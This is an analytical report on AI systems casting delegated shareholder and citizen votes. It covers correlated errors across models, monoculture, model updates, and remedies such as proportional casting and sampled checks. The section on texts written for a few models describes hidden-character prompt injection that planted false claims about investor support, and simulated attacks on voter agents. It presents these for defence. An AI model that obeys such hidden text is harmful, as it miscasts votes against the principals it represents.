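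*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that, on moral judgements, the leading models agreed with the majority of human judges on 88 to 89 percent of cases and with one another on 91 percent. If each case had two possible answers, any two models both disagreed with the human majority on about 7 percent of cases, compared with the 1.3 percent expected if their disagreements with the majority were independent.

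Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, had ten American and Chinese models choose between actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Each action expressed one of ten values, such as security or tradition, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. These counts had a correlation of 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the correlations between pairs of 47 Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. People answered far fewer questions, so chance exaggerates their differences. The models also matched the human average almost perfectly. Models this close to the average person would predict a group's typical choice well, but a principal with unusual values would gain little by switching between them.

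Some groups are badly represented whichever model they use. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), all three models predicted Democrats' answers about vaccine safety more accurately than Republicans'. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models from two families all exaggerated differences between social groups, by a factor of two to four in one test.

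Comparisons between groups can hide such errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a study by Zerhoudi in which shared errors cancelled when they affected two groups equally. If a model overstates support by 5 points among both men and women, the gap between them is correct, but overall support is 5 points too high, which could change the result of a vote.

### Why different models err together

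Different developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same misconceptions. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that some models are trained on text written by other models. They couldn't confirm either explanation because most developers keep their training data secret.

Developers then tune their models to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned in this way. Barmettler cites earlier research in which tuning moved models left from near the political centre. In Barmettler's own data, neither a model's country of origin nor whether its developer had published its weights predicted its political position. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that a different internal design may not be enough to make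 mistakes more diverse.

Models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same sources when they answer. The chatbots in Estin and colleagues' test, for example, often cited proxy advisers and press releases. An organisation has more control over these sources than over training, since it can give its delegates different research or check the documents they share. It could measure the effect of shared documents by running the same ballots with and without them and comparing κ.

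### What personal instructions change

A delegate has instructions from its principal, so it needn't follow the model's defaults. In Sweden, the models wrote in favour of a proposal 83 to 93 percent of the time when Bruinsma and colleagues told them to, and against it 97 to 99 percent of the time when told to oppose it. But a principal who says which side to take on every ballot has already done most of the work of voting. Delegation saves time only if the model can apply a general description to new proposals, and the model fills gaps in that description with its own assumptions.

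Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave general descriptions of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians to three families of models (Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral). The models were asked to choose between pairs of policies as each person would. The researchers used the real people's choices to place them on a map of political preferences, then did the same for their AI versions. In the main comparisons, the AI versions' positions had only 0.4 to 10.5 percent of the variance of the real people's. This held for all three families, so using several of them would not restore the missing range of opinion.

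Some errors differed between model families. In France and Brazil, Gemma and Qwen favoured the policy listed first, while Ministral favoured the second. These tendencies would partly cancel out if principals used all three.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then made the instructions clearer for one Qwen model by labelling the ends of the left-right scale "extreme left" and "extreme right". This changed 21 to 28 percent of its choices and brought the divide between left and right closer to the real one. But the model matched individual people's choices only 3 to 4 percentage points more often, and the range of preferences stayed narrow and shrank further in Chile.

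Instructions can therefore make votes look more varied without making the remaining errors independent. Suppose two systems each serve 5,000 principals, of whom 2,600 support a proposal. Without instructions, both systems cast every vote in favour, so 4,800 votes are wrong. With instructions, each casts 2,900 votes in favour and 2,100 against, because it overrates the proposal's benefits and misjudges 300 opponents. Only 600 votes are now wrong, but all of them favour the proposal. An observer who checked only whether the delegates voted alike would see divided votes and miss these errors.

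Better information about the principal may help more than clearer wording. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* reports that leading models improved substantially when given people's real answers to other questions in the same survey.

### Why everyone might choose the same system

Even if a mix of systems is safer for the group, each principal has a reason to choose the most accurate system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies this conflict in hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, choosing in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

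If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that chooses last gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently and might have found one that the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two firms would together hire better people if neither used it.

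The loss was about 4 percent in one example and about 0.2 percent in another, with three firms. The conditions also fail for some kinds of ranking error, and in one standard model sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

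The model partly fits voting. Like the firms, shareholders can each choose between their own judgement and a more accurate shared source. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because a firm that hires a candidate removes that person from the pool, whereas a shareholder's vote uses up nothing that other shareholders need. The harm in voting comes from losing the majority's ability to correct individual errors.

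That harm can be larger than in the hiring examples. In the earlier case of 101 shareholders, following one adviser lowered the majority's accuracy from 98 to 75 percent, although the adviser was more accurate than any single shareholder. Following an AI system with the same accuracy would have the same effect. The loss is smaller if the shareholders' own judgements aren't independent, for example because they already rely on chatbots that make similar mistakes.

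## What the cases share, and the systemic risks

When principals each pick the most accurate delegate they can find, nobody decides how many of them should share one. That number can therefore grow, and a single mistake can then do more damage. The table compares the main cases on five points that affect how large such a mistake could be and whether anybody would notice it.

| Case | Who writes the instructions | Distinct policies | Is the principal's own vote known? | Share of votes | Review before casting |
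|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-voting funds | Proxy adviser, or company management | A handful | No | About 2% | Little or none |
| Custom policies | Each client | Up to one per client | Partly, from ballots voted by hand | 86% of shares ISS processed in 2022 | Mostly on contested ballots |
| Vanguard's policy menu | Vanguard and proxy advisers | Five | No | 3.8% of eligible assets | None by the investor |
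| J.P. Morgan's Proxy IQ | J.P. Morgan | Not disclosed | No | One firm's US holdings | Staff, by the firm's account |
| Models imitating voters in experiments | Researchers | One profile per person, one model | Yes | None | None |
| Proposed AI representatives for fund investors | The system's designer and each investor | One per investor | Only if investors also vote | None yet | Investors can correct it |
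| Event Horizon's pool | Event Horizon and its users | One profile per user, one model | No | 7 million ARB before the cut | Optional preview |

Only the researchers running experiments know how each principal voted, and the models in those experiments cast no votes that count. Nobody has measured, ballot by ballot, how faithfully the delegates that cast real votes follow their principals.

The votes are also less independent than one would expect from the number of policies. Glass Lewis's clients apply their many policies to largely the same research, and Event Horizon's hundreds of profiles all ran on one model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in groups of AI agents. Agents that share a model, training or instructions can make the same mistake, yet designers treat agreement between agents as a sign that an answer is right.

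### How far a shared tilt moves a vote

Suppose a share s of the votes on a proposal runs on one system, and the system's tilt moves d percentage points of those votes from one side to the other. The total then moves by

s × d.

If the system casts 30 percent of the votes and lowers support among those votes by 10 percentage points, total support falls by 3 points. A proposal that would have received 52 percent gets 49 percent and fails. The table applies the same 30 percent share to tilts of the size that researchers have measured, and assumes that they all go against the proposal.

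| Source of the tilt | d | Total moves by | 52% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's error in the 2020 presidential vote share | 3.1 points | 0.9 points | 51.1% |
| The example above | 10 points | 3 points | 49.0% |
| Using AI trustees instead of copies | 13.9 points | 4.2 points | 47.8% |

Tilts in opposite directions offset each other. If a second system cast 20 percent of the votes and leaned 10 points the other way, the total in the example would move by only 1 point.

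The share s must be a share of votes cast, which can differ from the share owned. Brav (2026), in *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power*, found that even among institutions that vote, the average one votes 77 percent of the shares it reports. An institution that reports 10 percent of a company would then vote 7.7 percent of the shares. If shareholders vote three quarters of all shares, that is about 10 percent of the votes cast, so the corrections for unvoted holdings and for turnout can cancel out.

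Most shareholder proposals are too far from a majority for a shift of a few points to change the outcome. Average support was 27.9 percent in 2026, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). A system casting 30 percent of the votes would have to shift its support by 74 percentage points to pass the average proposal. But proposals on disclosing political spending averaged 42 percent support, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). A shift of 27 points would be enough to pass the average one of these, and a smaller shift would be enough for the many with above-average support.

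No single AI system is known to cast close to 30 percent of the votes at large companies. One model's share could still reach that level without a dominant firm, because Estin and colleagues expect that even the voting tools large funds build for themselves will mostly rely on the major language models. Outsiders can't currently calculate each model's share, because funds' filings record only how they voted.

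### Texts written for a few models

A flaw that causes errors at random will mostly affect lopsided ballots, where it doesn't change the result. Someone who knows about the flaw can choose to exploit it on close ballots instead. Suppose a system's votes could decide 20 of the 1,000 ballots it handles in a year. If the flaw misdirects its votes on 100 ballots chosen at random, about two results change. A sponsor who could trigger the flaw at will could change all 20 results by using it only 20 times. How rarely a bloc was pivotal in the past is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deliberate exploitation.

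A person might see little of such an attack. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* explains that Andrew Hall wrote false claims about investors' support for the Microsoft proposal in invisible characters, which the model read but a human reader would not see. Advanced models now often detect hidden text, but Hall found that they still sometimes fall for it. He also imagines a future in which three systems control 80 percent of proxy votes. An activist would then gain more from studying those three models than from persuading shareholders.

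Communications consultants already give this kind of advice. Estin and colleagues recommend that companies and activists treat each chatbot as a separate proxy adviser and tailor their material to it. They also suggest testing whether clients should "flood the zone" with press releases, which the chatbots cite heavily. This is legal persuasion rather than an attack, but it could shift many votes at once towards whichever side publishes more.

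In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks on AI agents that represent citizens, using data from a British deliberation experiment. The attacks' effect depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetorical strategy of the inserted text. Gudiño-Rosero also examined a defence that combines detecting inserted instructions, storing opinions in a structured form and training the agents to resist. All this evidence comes from trials, so it can't show how often an attack would work on a real ballot, where the opposing side can read the text and run it through the same models. But the incentive to attack grows as votes concentrate on fewer models, because an attacker who studies one model could then influence more votes.

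### Updates that change many votes at once

A developer can update a model between two ballots, which may change the votes of everyone who relies on it even though no principal has changed their mind. Most large US companies hold their annual meetings in the same few months, so an update in early April could affect a whole season of votes before anyone had compared the results.

No study has measured how a model update affects delegated votes. The differences between existing models give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Llama and Qwen3 gave opposite advice on at least 40 percent of Lee and Souther's shareholder proposals, although two successive versions of one model are probably more alike. ISS's guidelines brought the two models' advice closer together, which suggests that detailed written rules also protect a principal against the effects of updates.

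The effect on a total depends on whether the changed votes cancel out or all move the same way. Fulay and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading worsened a sudden fall in share prices, as an example of algorithms amplifying one another. Voting lacks that feedback unless delegates can see a running total, as they can in many DAOs. However, the market recovered within the day, and a company can't reverse a completed merger vote in the same way.

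*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which firms that depend on the same few cloud and model providers can all lose service at once. A fund could keep its old model for the whole season and test the new one on past ballots before switching, if the developer keeps the old version available.

### Less research and less checking

Shareholders who can buy cheap advice may do less research of their own, as in Malenko and Malenko's model of proxy advisers. Similarly, *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2025) shows that when investors vote for themselves through pass-through voting, the fund manager may collect less information, which makes the votes less informed. Investors who differ in their preferences may also keep their votes too often, giving up the manager's better information to express their own views.

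People may also delegate more than is good for the group. *Toward Web 4.0* describes two experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which participants could pass their votes to others. They delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted for rational voters, and in both experiments the groups did worse than if everyone had voted. A delegate available to everyone at almost no cost might make this worse.

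The possible loss is limited because many funds and most small investors now do little or no research, so an AI system would mostly add to the research being done. The loss would be concentrated among the large funds that now study contested ballots, whose votes are also the most likely to decide the outcome.

Principals who stop reading ballots also stop noticing errors. Suppose a delegate miscasts the votes of 500 of its 10,000 principals, always changing "for" to "against". If one principal in a hundred checks, about five will find a mistake. Each will see one wrong vote, which looks like a chance error, and only someone who collected all five reports would see that the errors went in the same direction. The real share who check may not be much higher than one in a hundred, since few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents, and doing so takes less effort than studying a company's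 ballot.

The damage may also build up over time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens who leave all of this to an AI proxy may have no firm convictions left for it to represent. They may also come to believe the proxy's account of what they want. Fidelity would then look high because the principal's views had moved toward the delegate's. This worry is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it so far. It applies less to small shareholders, who mostly don't vote now. Fulay and colleagues suggest that an AI representative that explains unexpected votes might even encourage them to participate.

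### Who writes the defaults

A principal who gives a delegate three sentences of instructions leaves the remaining decisions to others. The provider of the service decides which questions to ask and what the delegate should do when the answers don't settle a ballot, and the model's developer decides how to train it. A commentator quoted by IPE, a pensions industry magazine, said that AI relocates judgment rather than eliminating it. The provider's choices affect all its users, and the developer's affect the users of every service built on the model.

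The evidence is stronger for this risk than for the others, because reliance on defaults is easy to observe. More than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, according to Almazora. In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 55 percent said they were strongly interested in such programmes, yet only about 2 percent of the investors eligible for Vanguard's programme have joined.

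Fund managers already set voting defaults, but they have legal duties to their clients. A model's developer has no such duties to the shareholders whose votes its model influences. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists this concentration of authority in model providers among the risks that existing frameworks overlook. How much authority providers have in practice depends on how specific the instructions are. A model has far more discretion when an investor has answered five questions than when a fund has given it a forty-page voting policy.

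### Reasons to expect little harm

The record of proxy advisers is reassuring because robo-voters rarely decided the outcome of a vote. Most funds also use custom policies, and AI could make these cheaper. Paul Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that managers may write separate policies for individual funds, so that companies would face fewer "house votes", in which a whole firm votes the same way. AI delegates would then make votes less alike. Models also differ, sometimes sharply, as they did on Swiss referendums.

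An AI delegate may also serve people who would otherwise not vote. Suppose 2,900 of 10,000 shareholders with equal holdings vote by hand, and 45 percent of them support a proposal, while 60 percent of the other 7,100 would support it if they voted. True support is about 56 percent, but the proposal fails with 45 percent of the votes cast. If the 7,100 use a delegate that records each vote correctly 70 percent of the time, it records 54 percent of them as supporters, total support is 51 percent and the proposal passes. A bias that lowered recorded support among the 7,100 by 2 points would be enough to defeat it. With a bias of 3 points, the total would be 49 percent, which is still closer to true support than the 45 percent without a delegate. The bias would have to exceed 9 points to make the total less accurate than having no delegate.

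In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested this idea with data from Aarau, a Swiss city whose residents voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund. They used surveys to identify the voters most likely to abstain, those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions, and replaced their ballots with votes by language models. When AI voters replaced up to three quarters of this group, they restored up to 50 percent more of the lost agreement with the full result than when they replaced randomly chosen voters.

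The models managed this although they predicted individual ballots very badly, scoring about 6 percent for agreement with people's real choices on the actual Aarau ballot, compared with 84.5 percent in US presidential elections. Aarau's counting method, equal shares, helped. It divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each voter's part only on projects that voter supported. Cheap projects can win with little support, so the list of winners changes little when some ballots are wrong. A corporate vote has one winner and lacks this protection. The "abstainers" had also all voted in reality, and people who never vote may be harder to predict.

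These arguments support letting AI delegates vote on behalf of people who don't currently vote. They are weaker for large funds that would replace their own analysts with AI delegates. The record so far is reassuring, but it comes from a period when language models decided few votes.

### Which remedy corrects which error

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Personal instructions | One policy applied to principals who differ | The model's assumptions where the instructions are silent |
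| Several models | Failures, attacks and updates that affect one model | Tilts that the models share |
| Proportional casting | A small tilt switching a whole block of votes | The tilt itself |
| Abstaining or asking when unsure | Guesses on unfamiliar ballots | Confident mistakes |
| Sampled checks | Tilts that nobody has noticed | Rare failures between checks |
| Disclosure | Hidden concentration and hidden defaults | Attackers' ability to study the model |

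Personal instructions work best when they are detailed, but these take time to write, and most principals delegate to save time. Letting people correct a delegate after each vote spreads this effort over the year, but it only works if they check how the delegate voted.

Using several models protects against less than it seems to. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. Asking one model several times was almost useless, because its errors were nearly identical each time (the median correlation was 1.00). Among open models from different families, the correlation was still about 0.6. Li and Hai measure the correlation between the underlying scores that lead each model to approve or reject, which is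 higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. If each model is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the majority of an unlimited number of models is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With p at 0.9 and ρ at 0.6, the result is 4.9 percent. Any number of such models would therefore only halve the 10 percent error rate of one.

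Li and Hai gained more by changing how many models had to approve. A fund that thinks wrongly approving a merger is much worse than wrongly rejecting one could require four approvals out of five instead of three. Choosing the threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is, and allowing for correlation between the models' errors, reduced losses by about 16 percent compared with majority rule. More than four fifths of that reduction came from weighting the mistakes alone. The tasks had right answers, so the result applies more to ballots that pool information than to ballots that add up preferences.

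Proportional casting is the most effective protection against small tilts in a large fund. If the fund's AI representatives are off by 3 points, the fund miscasts only 3 percent of its votes, whereas under the majority rule the same error can put the whole block on the wrong side. The drawback is that a fund has little influence when its investors are almost evenly split.

A delegate could also ask its principal when it can't tell how they would vote. AI Frontiers suggests that it guess the answer to a new question and then check with the voter, so that both learn how often it needs to ask. The delegate would have to judge when to ask from its record with similar ballots and similar people, because a consistent answer is no sign of a correct one. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude nearly always repeated its answers, including the wrong ones.

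If the principal doesn't reply, the delegate can abstain, and the SEC's new guidance lets an adviser and a passive client agree to limit voting to specified matters. But abstaining can also bias the result. Suppose 5,200 principals support a proposal and 4,800 oppose it, and the delegate abstains for 10 percent of supporters and 2 percent of opponents because it has less information about the supporters. The proposal then fails by 4,704 votes to 4,680, even though every vote the delegate cast matched its principal's preference.

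Sampled checks measure fidelity directly. The operator picks principals at random, asks how they would vote before showing them the delegate's choice, and records the direction of each mismatch. If the delegate miscasts about one vote in ten, a sample of 400 estimates its tilt on a ballot with a standard error of about 1.6 points, enough to notice a tilt of 3 or 4 points. A fund with millions of investors could afford this, even if few of them would join a voting programme. The operator would have to weight the sample by shareholding, and people who answer may differ from those who don't. To catch failures that affect one ballot in ten, the operator would also have to repeat the check on many ballots. Fulay and colleagues propose similar tests against investors' own votes, followed by pilots with asset managers.

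Disclosure would let outsiders work out how many votes depend on each model, but current policy focuses on proxy advisers. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in December 2026 that managers remain responsible for their votes and should rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department has withdrawn a 1987 letter that had ruled out enforcement action against ISS. If ten managers left ISS for different tools built on the same model, neither step would reveal it.

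Publishing a delegate's full instructions would also help a sponsor test a proposal's wording against that delegate. A manager could publish its voting principles and the name of the model before the season, then release the exact instructions afterwards so that researchers could rerun the ballots. As a further safeguard, Hall proposes that the software reword each proposal slightly and warn the user if the recommendation changes, which wouldn't require publishing anything.
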